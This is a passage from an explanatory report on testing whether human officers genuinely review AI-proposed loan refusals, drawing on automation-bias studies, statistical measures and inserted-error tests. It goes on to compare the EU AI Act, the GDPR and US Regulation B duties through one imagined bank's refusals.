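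These techniques also don't show that a review was careful. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish whether the reviewer decided correctly. If officer 231 confirms 30 refusals in four minutes without opening a file, the bank will have 30 approvals with valid signatures and timestamps, all given by the right person before the letters were sent. But nobody can later change the log to hide that the reviews took only four minutes.

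## Testing whether the review works

An officer who checks nothing can still leave a complete record of confirmations. Suppose 2% of the refusals a scoring system proposes are wrong. One officer confirms 30 proposals a day without reading them. A colleague reads all 30 of hers and never misses a mistake. On 55% of days her files contain no mistakes, so she also confirms all 30, and the two officers' records show the same signatures, timestamps and outcomes.

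A difference appears only over many files. An officer who notices half of the mistakes overrides about one proposal in 100, and she has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 files without an override. Ten working days without an override are therefore a good reason to look more closely, but the system may have been right every time. Because the two officers differ in what they do with a wrong proposal, the bank has to find out which proposals were wrong, or insert some wrong ones itself, to tell them apart.

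### The Cigna claim reviews

A well-known dispute about approvals given without real review concerns Cigna, a US health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal company records, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared the treatment on each claim with the diagnosis and flagged combinations Cigna did not consider acceptable. According to the report, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

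Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program checks the billing codes of common, low-cost procedures and speeds up payments to doctors. It also said nobody is denied care because the review takes place after treatment, although a patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. The average doesn't show how the doctors reviewed the claims, because a doctor who looks at a list of 50 claims for one minute and signs them all also averages 1.2 seconds. A minute may be enough to confirm that all 50 have the same mismatch between treatment and diagnosis, but not to learn whether one patient had a medical reason for the test. Whether the review was adequate therefore depends on what the doctors were supposed to decide. If they only had to check codes, their signatures added little because the program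 had already checked them. If they had to judge whether each patient needed the treatment, they didn't have enough time.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including the argument that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. The ruling did not establish how the doctors worked, because at that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. Any later rulings would be listed on the court's docket.

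### Professionals who overrode the system and did no better

In the largest recent experiment on oversight of lending and hiring, participants often overrode the system, but this did not improve their decisions. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. To represent work, each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. To represent repaying a loan, each decided how much of a 300-point return to pay back to someone who had lent them 100 points.

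The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system to predict the results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and came to favour men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" kind used neither. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some worked alone, some with the fair system and some with the generic one. The researchers told those using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

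Even when the system favoured one applicant most strongly, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and a coin would have managed 50%. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. Their results hardly changed either:

| Group | Result without AI | Result with AI | Result of always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers, generic system | 109 points repaid | 110 | 120 |
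| Bankers, fair system | 109 points repaid | 107 | 115 |
| Recruiters, generic system | 59 sums solved | 60 | 65 |
| Recruiters, fair system | 59 sums solved | 60 | 61 |

The professionals working alone did about as well as random selection. The last column may overstate how well the systems did, because the researchers did not test them on a separate group of applicants.

Still, the advice affected whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans on average. With the fair system they no longer favoured women, and with the generic system they chose Italians less often. Accounts of the generic system's effect on gender bias differ. A shorter conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the system turned the bias against men into one against women. The detailed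 analysis in the full report describes a weaker bias against men overall and a reversal among male participants.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. The override rate was close to half, which a supervisor who saw nothing else might have taken as a sign of independent judgment. But participants had little basis for overriding, because they saw only six facts about each applicant and never learned how their choices turned out. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Choosing between two strangers by their age and income is also very different from reading a mortgage file, so the experiment is better evidence that overriding can be useless than of how often loan officers do it.

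### What happens when the advice is wrong

Radiologists in another experiment followed the suggestions much more closely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

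Part of that gap could come from good suggestions helping rather than bad ones doing harm. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals separates the two effects by including a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that correct advice in the study made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably ten times the odds), while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Bad suggestions therefore do cause harm, though possibly less than the mammogram figures suggest.

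An improvement in average accuracy can hide poor review. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. A hospital could have good reasons to adopt such a tool and still have doctors who miss most of its mistakes. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) gives a reason to also compare the clinician using AI with the model alone. In its clinical data, the clinician with AI did better than the clinician alone but no better than the model alone.

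The bank can collect the model's decisions without extra work because the log already contains every proposal. A decision by an officer who cannot see the score takes twelve minutes, so the bank should spend most of its testing budget on these decisions. Gaube and colleagues define synergy as a person and a system doing better together than either does alone, and consider it the most demanding form of effective oversight. A less demanding form is detecting errors, and a third is taking over when the system fails. An officer who only has to catch misread payslips doesn't need to judge credit risk better than the model, as long as he catches them without spoiling too many sound decisions.

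Training and experience seem to help, though researchers disagree on how much. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases and only 20 trainees, found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among more senior trainees. The most experienced readers in the mammogram study still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, so a bank should not assume that its senior officers will avoid automation bias.

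*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving people visual or written reasons for an AI's advice does not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. The Parliament Magazine opinion piece *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment by its contributors in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. The article also reports that child welfare experts in the UK did correct wrong algorithmic advice. It argues that the law should require tests because oversight sometimes works and sometimes fails.

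The professionals who ignored the machine and the radiologists who followed it can both be typical, because how much people rely on a machine varies with the task. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-generated product advertisements, shows this within a single team. Reviewers rejected 153 of 187 warnings about pronunciation but accepted 75% of the warnings about how the product looked, although only 46% of those matched the judgment of reviewers who had not seen the warnings. Perhaps they could hear for themselves whether a word sounded wrong. Similarly, a loan officer may spot a wrong name on a payslip but be unable to judge independently whether 14 months in a job is a serious risk.

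### Whether reviewers should see the output first

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have the reviewer record a provisional view before seeing the AI's output. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities on X-rays. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, so the procedure did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. They also found the AI's advice less useful.

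*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a later trial, points the other way on one measure. In it, 70 US physicians worked through written cases based on real patients. Some consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start, and others wrote down their own answers before asking it for a second opinion. The second group averaged 75% using conventional resources and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The first group averaged 85%, and chance could explain the difference between 85% and 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that used the AI from the start did 8.9% better, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

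These results conflict less than they seem to. The AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored 87% to 90% on its own (the paper's figures vary). When advice is that good, accepting it more readily raises the average score. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial can't show which order protects better against a mistake. A bank whose score is right 98% of the time would probably also get better average results by showing it first, but the officer's job is to catch the errors in the other 2%.

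The studies' results on time also differ. Fogliato and colleagues found that provisional answers did not lengthen the task. In the physicians' trial, cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the AI second, a difference that chance could explain. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed instructions, the AI-second average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant. An extra minute and a half per file would add about 45 minutes to the day of an officer with 30 files.

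Both experiments tested the order of steps within a review. They did not compare approving a decision before it takes effect with reviewing it afterwards, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A bank can use either order of steps under prior approval, during a veto period or in a later review, so these trials are not evidence that people should approve decisions in advance.

Recording an officer's view before he sees the AI's proposal also makes it possible to measure the proposal's influence. If he sees a proposed refusal and refuses, nobody can tell whether he would have refused anyway. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with online workers, showed the AI's recommendation only after an initial choice, so that its effect on the final choice would be visible. The bank could do the same for one file in ten. Suppose that in this sample the AI proposes refusing 200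 applications. Officers first want to grant 40 of them, but refuse 30 of those 40 after seeing the proposal. The AI has changed 30 decisions, and a senior colleague can check whether those changes were right.

This works only if the AI's assessment is independent of the officer's. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but found signs in the transcripts that it did not. If a language model reads the officer's provisional view before drafting its own, its agreement may be mere repetition.

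### What ordinary records can measure

**Time per case** is the easiest measure to collect, and the best at exposing reviews too short to be real. The bank first needs to know how long a proper review takes, which it can learn by timing a few competent officers who know to read carefully. Figures from other fields give only a rough idea. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an experiment on court cases in which the defendant never responded, puts the typical time for court staff at about four minutes a case.

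The bank should look at the median review time and the share of files reviewed in less than a plausible minimum time, because a single file left open can distort the average. If an officer confirms 29 files in five seconds each and leaves the thirtieth open during an hour's lunch, his average is about two minutes, but his median is five seconds.

Critics object that time targets teach people to wait. If the software refuses to accept a decision before two minutes have passed, an officer can open the file, answer an email and come back. This is a good objection to using time as a target, but a weaker one to using it as an alarm, which sets no minimum for officers to meet. A bank that already has a minimum can check whether people are waiting it out. If half of all decisions arrive within five seconds after the two-minute mark, most of those officers are probably waiting for the minimum to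 pass. The bank can also check which documents they opened, though someone determined to cheat can open documents without reading them.

**The override rate** is easy to count, but it can mean almost anything unless the bank knows how often the system errs. If every override is right, then:

share of errors caught = override rate ÷ error rate

An override rate of 2% therefore means that officers catch every error if the system is wrong in 2% of cases, and only a fifth of them if it is wrong in 10%. If some overrides are mistaken, the same 2% fits a third possibility. All three banks in this table made 1,000 proposals and recorded 20 overrides:

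| | Wrong proposals | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Bank B | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Bank C | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

To find the error rate, the bank can have a second officer decide a random sample of the system's proposed refusals without seeing the score or the first officer's decision. Suppose she reads 300 and finds 12 that the bank should have granted, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.3% to 6.9%. If officers override 2% of proposed refusals and every override is right, they could be catching anywhere from 29% to 87% of the errors. This range is too wide to tell a good review from a poor one, and it doesn't account for the second officer's mistakes.

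**Reversal on appeal** depends on who appeals. If 50 of 2,000 refused applicants appeal and the bank reverses 30 of the refusals, the reversal rate is 60%. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be as low as 1.5% if everyone with a good case appealed, or far higher if many did not. The rate also combines two kinds of reversal. Perhaps 20 of the 30 applicants sent new documents that the first officer could not have known about, and in the other 10 cases he missed something in the file. Only those 10 are evidence about the quality of his review, so the bank should record the reason for each reversal.

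**Agreement between reviewers** can look impressive by chance. Suppose two officers separately consider the same 100 proposed refusals and each overrides 5, but they choose the same file only once. They agree on 92 files out of 100. Two people who each picked 5 files at random would agree on about 90.5 on average. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

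(92 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5) = 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these two officers hardly agree about which refusals are doubtful. For comparison, the three experts who marked the diagnoses in the primary care simulation scored about 0.90 on a version of kappa.

The officers must also work independently of the machine. In the study of product advertisements, reviewers who could not see the AI's findings marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average, compared with 58% for the majority of reviewers who could. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the findings were hidden, but came close to the others when the findings were visible (59% against 64%). A manager could mistake this agreement for quality when the reviewers had only read the same suggestions. The comparison involved only two reviewers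 without the findings, and reviewing advertisements is not high-stakes, but a score that every officer sees could have the same effect.

### Inserting errors on purpose

The most direct test is to give reviewers proposals the bank knows are wrong. AESIA calls this a "forced error" mode and recommends it to counter automation bias. In its insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In its public aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The provider builds the function, and the deployer uses it before launch and later in training.

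Suppose six loan officers each receive 10 inserted errors and together catch 42 of the 60, a catch rate of 70%. Another 60 errors would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.70, n is 60 and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The range is about 57% to 80%. To narrow it to about five points either side of 70%, the bank would need about 320 errors.

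The width of the interval matters when the bank uses the catch rate to choose an arrangement. The earlier calculation of the value of reviewing refusals before they take effect used an error rate of 4%, a loss of 2,000 euros and a share beyond repair of 20%. With a catch rate of 70%, early review is worth 11.20 euros a case. At the ends of the interval, it is worth about 9 or 13 euros. If delay costs 10 euros a case, the test doesn't show whether early review is worth more than it costs.

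The interval also assumes that each error is a separate trial with the same chance of being caught. If one officer catches all 10 and another catches 3, the result depends heavily on which officers took part, and the real uncertainty is larger than the interval shows. Results for individual officers are even less certain. An officer who catches 6 of 10 has an interval of 31% to 83%, and one who catches 8 of 10 has an interval of 49% to 94%, so the bank should not rank officers on these results.

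The test must also include sound proposals, because an officer who overrides everything catches every error. Suppose the 60 errors are among 600 files and the officers also override 27 of the 540 sound refusals, or 5%. Errors are rarer in real work than in the test, so a larger share of real overrides will be wrong. If the system is wrong in 2% of 1,000 real refusals, then at the same rates the officers will correct 14 of the 20 wrong ones and overturn 49 of the 980 sound ones, and fewer than a quarter of their overrides will be right. Whether the review is still worthwhile depends on how the bank weighs refusing a good borrower against making a loan that goes unpaid.

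The choice of errors also affects the result. An officer who opens a payslip can easily see that the system read 4,800 euros as 1,800, but can't learn about an applicant's parental leave from the file if the file doesn't mention it. The bank can base its inserted errors on mistakes it found through complaints, in roughly the same proportions, and report separately how many of the serious ones officers missed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends testing whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants than for others. A bank could use pairs of files that contain the same error and differ only in the applicant's nationality. It would need to compare the catch rates for each nationality, because an overall rate would not show that officers caught the error for Germans and missed it for Italians.

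The main objection to this method is that staff may recognise the inserted errors. In a test environment they know they are being tested and probably read more carefully than usual. Errors are also more common there. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram study were wrong, and someone who finds a mistake in every third file may stay more alert than someone who finds one in fifty. The catch rate from an announced test is therefore better read as a measure of officers' ability than of their usual performance.

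The bank can estimate the difference by comparing how officers work in each setting. If they spend a median of nine minutes on a file in the test and two minutes in real work, the bank can't assume that the 70% applies to real work. It can also make the test harder to recognise by using old applications with the names changed, since invented ones often have suspiciously round numbers. After the test, it can ask the officers which files they suspected were test files. Suppose they suspected 15 of the 60 and caught 14 of those. That means they caught 28 of the other 45, or 62%. This may underestimate their ability, because an officer who has just found a mistake is more likely to suspect that somebody put it there.

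Airport security goes further and projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-rays of real bags, telling the screener after he responds that the image was a test. AESIA advises against inserting errors in live use because they could lead to a real mistake. In a bank, a false proposal about a real applicant might lead to a real refusal. A lender that wants to test officers unannounced could add wholly fictitious applicants to the live queue, but it would have to keep them out of its credit statistics and configure the mail server so that it can never send them a letter. This would still depart from AESIA's advice, and a bank that cannot reliably block the letters should stay with the test environment.

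A low catch rate may be the fault of the officers or of the conditions they work in. The same officers may do much better with 15 files a day instead of 30, or with the payslips beside the score instead of behind a link, and the bank can test both changes with a new set of errors. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An officer who learns that he missed four out of five misread payslips knows to open the payslip next time. If officers still miss most errors after such changes, the bank has the evidence that Green wants institutions to obtain before relying on human review, and it should no longer count that review as a safeguard.

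## One loan refusal examined under both kinds of rules

The imaginary bank now also lends in the United States through a subsidiary, a national bank with more than $30 billion in assets. The subsidiary uses the same scoring model, cut-off and screen. In March 2028 officer 231 confirms the refusal of application 4417 in Europe, and a colleague in Ohio confirms the refusal of a house buyer with the same income, score and payment history. EU law applies to the first refusal and US law to the second.

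### What the European authorities would request

The European applicant complains in October that nobody looked at her file. Article 85 of the AI Act lets her take the complaint to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. For a bank's credit scoring, this is normally the national financial supervisor, though a member state may choose another body. Her complaint may lead to an investigation of the scoring system, but not to a new decision on her mortgage.

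The Act fixes the order of requests only for source code, which comes last. A sensible authority would probably proceed like this:

1. It asks for the provider's instructions for use and the bank's fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires this assessment from banks that score people's creditworthiness, and it must describe the human oversight. The authority may already have the results, because the bank has to notify it of them.
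2. It asks who carried out the oversight. The bank can show officer 231's training record and his power to grant loans of up to 300,000 euros.
3. It asks for the logs from the months around March, which show how often refusals followed low scores.
4. It asks for the oversight record of application 4417 and a sample of others. The bank can show what was on the officer's screen, which files he opened and why he agreed.
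5. It asks the provider for technical documentation and the data used to develop the system. It can demand the source code only with reasons, and only if the documents and tests have not settled the question.

The bank must cooperate with these requests under *Article 26*, as the European Commission reproduces it.

The data protection authority would probably start with the record of application 4417, because Article 22 of the GDPR concerns the decision to refuse this particular applicant. The GDPR also requires the bank to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a missing record counts against it.

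A third authority may become involved if the bank buys a system based on a language model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, gives the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them. That responsibility covers users only if they belong to the same company as the provider. If the bank bought an underwriting assistant from such a company, the AI Office would question the company and the national authority would question the bank.

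### What the US examiners would request

An OCC examiner would probably review the model in a routine examination, even if no one had complained. She might first check whether the mortgage score is in the bank's inventory and how the bank rated it. She would then read the validation report, the developers' replies to its criticisms, and finally the monitoring results. The bank could hand over all of this without mentioning the Ohio applicant, who is one row among thousands in the monitoring data. If a language model had read the applicant's payslips, the examiner could use the OCC's November framework to ask who approves or monitors the language model's actions.

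A second examiner would look at the refusal itself. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed duties. At banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) checks compliance with both. Its examiner might sample refused applications, compare each notice's date with that of the completed application, and check the stated reasons against the file.

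### The notice of reasons

Regulation B gives the bank 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. If the Ohio application was complete on 14 March, the bank has until 13 April, which also limits how long a refusal can wait for a reviewer. Leaving the application open when no reviewer responds protects the applicant at first, but the bank breaches Regulation B if the file is still in the queue on 14 April.

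The notice must be in writing and include the decision, the lender's name and address, a statement of the law against discrimination, and the supervising agency's name and address. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it must also either give the specific reasons or offer to supply them within 30 days if the applicant asks within 60 days. The sample forms in CustomsMobile's copy of the federal code, *Appendix C to Part 1002*, still referred to both options when checked on 24 August 2026.

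The bank can't simply write that the applicant scored 580 and needed 600. Under the regulation, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The official interpretation also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

The bank therefore needs the officer's typed reason before it sends the notice, because it shows whether he followed the score or decided for a different reason. Suppose the Ohio officer, like officer 231, gave the missed payment on his screen no weight and refused because the instalment was too high for the applicant's income. If the server prints the explanation from the screen, the notice will include a reason he rejected and omit the one that decided the case. If he had only followed the score, the system's factors would be the right ones to print.

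A refusal can also take effect before any letter goes out. In a CFPB example, a lender tells a consumer that it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on her record. That lender has refused an application and owes her a notice. By the same logic, a bank's chatbot could refuse an applicant in conversation, without an officer being involved or the approval system recording it.

The closest EU equivalent is Article 86 of the AI Act, which lets a person ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or to mention a system. It is uncertain whether Article 86 already applies, because the EU postponed only the rules in another chapter, but those rules define which systems are high-risk. This uncertainty no longer matters for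 a refusal in 2028.

### How long the US file must last

Regulation B requires the bank to keep its records of an application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, which for the Ohio refusal means until 16 April 2030. These records are the application, the recorded information the bank used to evaluate it, and the notice with its reasons. If the bank learns that it is under investigation, it must keep them until the matter ends. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the duty still applies when an applicant does not respond to a notice that her application is incomplete. So if an AI agent asks for a missing payslip, gets no reply and closes the file two weeks later, the bank must still keep the records.

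Applicants have five years to sue, up from two before the Dodd-Frank Act, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). If the bank deletes the Ohio file in April 2030, the applicant could still sue for almost three more years, and the bank would have no evidence. She could claim her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, punitive damages are limited to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower.

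### The rules point by point

In this table, "stated" means the legal text or guidance contains the point, and "inferred" means the point follows from the text or from what it omits.

| | EU AI Act | US model risk guidance | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit examined | The AI system in use, with single decisions as evidence (inferred) | The model (stated) | The single application (stated) |
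| When a person must act | No fixed moment for credit scoring (inferred), but people must be able to intervene during use (stated) | Generally before first use, then at intervals (stated) | Never, since software can send the notice (inferred) |
| Who that person is | Someone with competence, training and authority (stated) | Experts able to challenge the developers (stated) | Nobody in particular (inferred) |
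| What the bank records | Events that the system logs automatically (stated) | The model, recommendations, responses and exceptions (stated) | The application, the information used, the notice and its reasons (stated) |
| Time and identity evidence | None prescribed for credit scoring (inferred) | None prescribed (inferred) | The notice date, to show that the bank met the deadline (inferred), but no reviewer's name (inferred) |
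| Retention | At least six months, within the bank's financial-services documentation (stated) | No fixed period (inferred) | 25 months after the notice (stated) |
| Legal force | Binding from 2 December 2027 (stated) | Not enforceable (stated) | Binding now (stated) |
| Penalty | A fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover (stated) | None for departing from the guidance, but possible action against unsafe practices (stated) | Actual and punitive damages (stated) |
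| Generative and agentic systems | Covered if their purpose is credit scoring (inferred) | Excluded (stated) | Covered, because the duties do not depend on the technology (inferred) |

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the fine, which for a large bank is capped at the higher of the two amounts. The Act covers generative and agentic systems according to their purpose, but its amended text also names both in a new annex listing the types of systems that outside assessors may apply to examine.

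The two sets of rules also differ in which conventional models they cover. According to the law firm William Fry, the European Commission's draft guidelines do not treat a system used solely for pricing as high-risk. The US guidance would cover a model that only sets mortgage rates, if it meets the general definition of a model.

Many simple scoring models use logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability. The European Central Bank (2026) asked the EU to expressly exclude such models from the high-risk category, arguing that a small, stable set of parameters fully explains their results. The European Parliament and Council did not include this exclusion in the amending regulation. A bank that scores people with logistic regression therefore has no express exemption, though it might still argue that its model is not an AI system.

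### The EU clauses for financial institutions

The AI Act lets the bank keep its logs within its financial-services documentation and meet its monitoring duty by following the rules on internal governance, which cover responsibilities and risk controls. The bank can therefore store the log for application 4417 with the loan file instead of in a separate AI archive.

If the bank built the system, complying with the same governance rules also satisfies most of Article 17's requirement that providers have a quality management system. The bank must still meet the requirements for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

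The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends this treatment to insurers and other financial institutions that must follow similar governance rules.

None of these clauses covers human oversight. The European Banking Authority, which develops common rules and guidelines for EU banks, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* reports that it found no significant contradictions, but noted that the Act has no comparable shortcut for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, even where financial law already has extensive requirements. A bank can thus point to its governance rules when asked how it monitors the scoring system, but not when asked whether officer 231 had the training and authority to override it.

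Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank that calculates its capital requirements with its own models to document when staff may override a rating, who is responsible for each override and how the overridden cases later performed. The requirement resembles the advice that US agencies dropped in April 2026, but it is binding. If the mortgage score also serves as the rating, the officers' override records can help the bank meet it.

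### Two supervisors for one model

The monitoring clause depends on someone checking that the bank follows the governance rules. The European Central Bank (ECB) does this for the largest euro area banks, but it does not apply the AI Act. In its March 2026 opinion, it warned that banking supervisors generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the Act. The ECB also lacked a clear legal basis for passing its own findings to market surveillance authorities, although those authorities must report relevant findings to it.

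Suppose the bank's supervisor finds in June 2028 that the bank rarely compares its mortgage score with actual repayments. The market surveillance authority that investigates the complaint in October would want to know this, because it bears directly on whether the monitoring clause protects the bank. If the supervisor has no legal basis for sharing the finding, the authority may have to repeat the investigation. The European Central Bank proposed amending Article 74 to allow the exchange, but the amending regulation left that article unchanged.

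The two supervisors may also give conflicting instructions about the same model. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines typically place models that calculate capital for loan portfolios outside the high-risk category, unless the bank also uses them for credit scoring. But under the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank's internal model should play an essential role in approving credit, so the two uses are hard to separate. The banking supervisor might tell the bank to give more weight to how long applicants have been in their current job, because this improves its loss forecasts. The market surveillance authority might later object that the change disadvantages people returning from parental leave.

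The European Central Bank acknowledged that even sharing information well would not fully resolve such conflicts, and it expected the two supervisors to assess each model at different times. The lending bank can at least have one team receive both sets of findings and check each proposed change against both laws before developers start work.

### A validated model without evidence of review

Suppose the bank has an inventory entry, a thorough validation report and four years of outcomes analysis for its mortgage score, but its only record for application 4417 is "score 580, refused 16 March". It records every other refusal the same way, with only a score and a date.

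The OCC examiner would probably find nothing wrong with the model. The CFPB examiner might also miss the gap, because the notice would match the system's factors and no officer would have given a reason that contradicted it. In Europe, the market surveillance authority could learn from training records and tests that officers were able to intervene, but not whether any did.

The bank would be in the worst position under Article 22 of the GDPR. It cannot show that a person took part in the decision, so it may have to rely on the contract exception, which requires human intervention on request. If the bank believed its officers were reviewing every refusal, it may never have set up a procedure for such requests, and could then be in breach even if the exception applied.

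The validation report can't fill the gap, and the bank can't recreate the reviews in October.

### A complete case file for an unvalidated model

Suppose the bank has the full sample record for every refusal, with screenshots, signatures and timestamps, but nobody has validated the model. The developers built it using loans from a recession, so it marks down applicants who are new to their jobs, although most of them now repay.

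Of 2,000 proposed refusals in a year, 200 are wrong for this reason. The officers catch half of these errors and refuse the other 100 applicants. Each of those applicants has a complete file showing that a competent person spent thirteen minutes on the case. The data protection authority might accept that people took part in all these decisions. The Ohio notices might be accurate too, since a notice can accurately describe a mistaken judgment.

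Under the AI Act, the missing tests would be a breach by the provider, which must test a high-risk system and ensure that it reaches an appropriate level of accuracy. If the bank built the system, the bank would be liable. Careful review by loan officers would not remedy the breach, because oversight under Article 14 is meant for the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements.

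In the United States, the OCC would not criticize the lender for the missing validation alone. Regulation B is stricter if the model uses the applicant's age as a predictive factor. It allows this only in a system that the lender developed and validated with accepted statistical methods and revalidates periodically, so using age in an unvalidated model would breach binding law.

The bank could repair this failure more easily than the missing reviews. If 100 overrides give "time in job" as the reason, the developers have a strong hint about where the model goes wrong, and they can use the saved inputs to recalculate each case with a corrected version. The bank can then reopen the 100 wrongful refusals, though some applicants may already have lost the house they wanted.

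### What one set of records can serve

| Record | Duties it can help to meet | What still needs separate work |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, score, model version and times for each case | AI Act logs, the Regulation B file, and model monitoring on both sides | A deletion date for each country |
| The officer's reason and powers | Evidence under Article 22 of the GDPR, reasons in the Ohio notice, and override analysis | Tests of whether the officers catch mistakes |
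| Validation report | US guidance, and part of the technical documentation if the bank built the system | Evidence about any single refusal |
| Training and assignment of officers | The AI Act's duty to use competent overseers, and OCC questions about generative systems | Proof that an officer reviewed a given file |
| Refusal letter | The Regulation B notice in Ohio | A European letter, and information for applicants about the use of a high-risk system |

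A single archive can hold the case records from both countries if each file has its own deletion date. The bank might keep the Ohio file until March 2033, when the applicant's time to sue ends, and application 4417 only until March 2031. If it used the later date for both, it would keep the European applicant's financial records for two extra years without good reason.

The bank's developers can run the same discrimination test in the US and the EU, but they should store the data separately. When someone in the US applies for a loan to buy a home to live in, Regulation B requires the lender to ask for information such as ethnicity, race and sex, and to keep it with the application. In the EU, the amended AI Act allows the bank to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias only where other data would not be enough. The bank must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias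 or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
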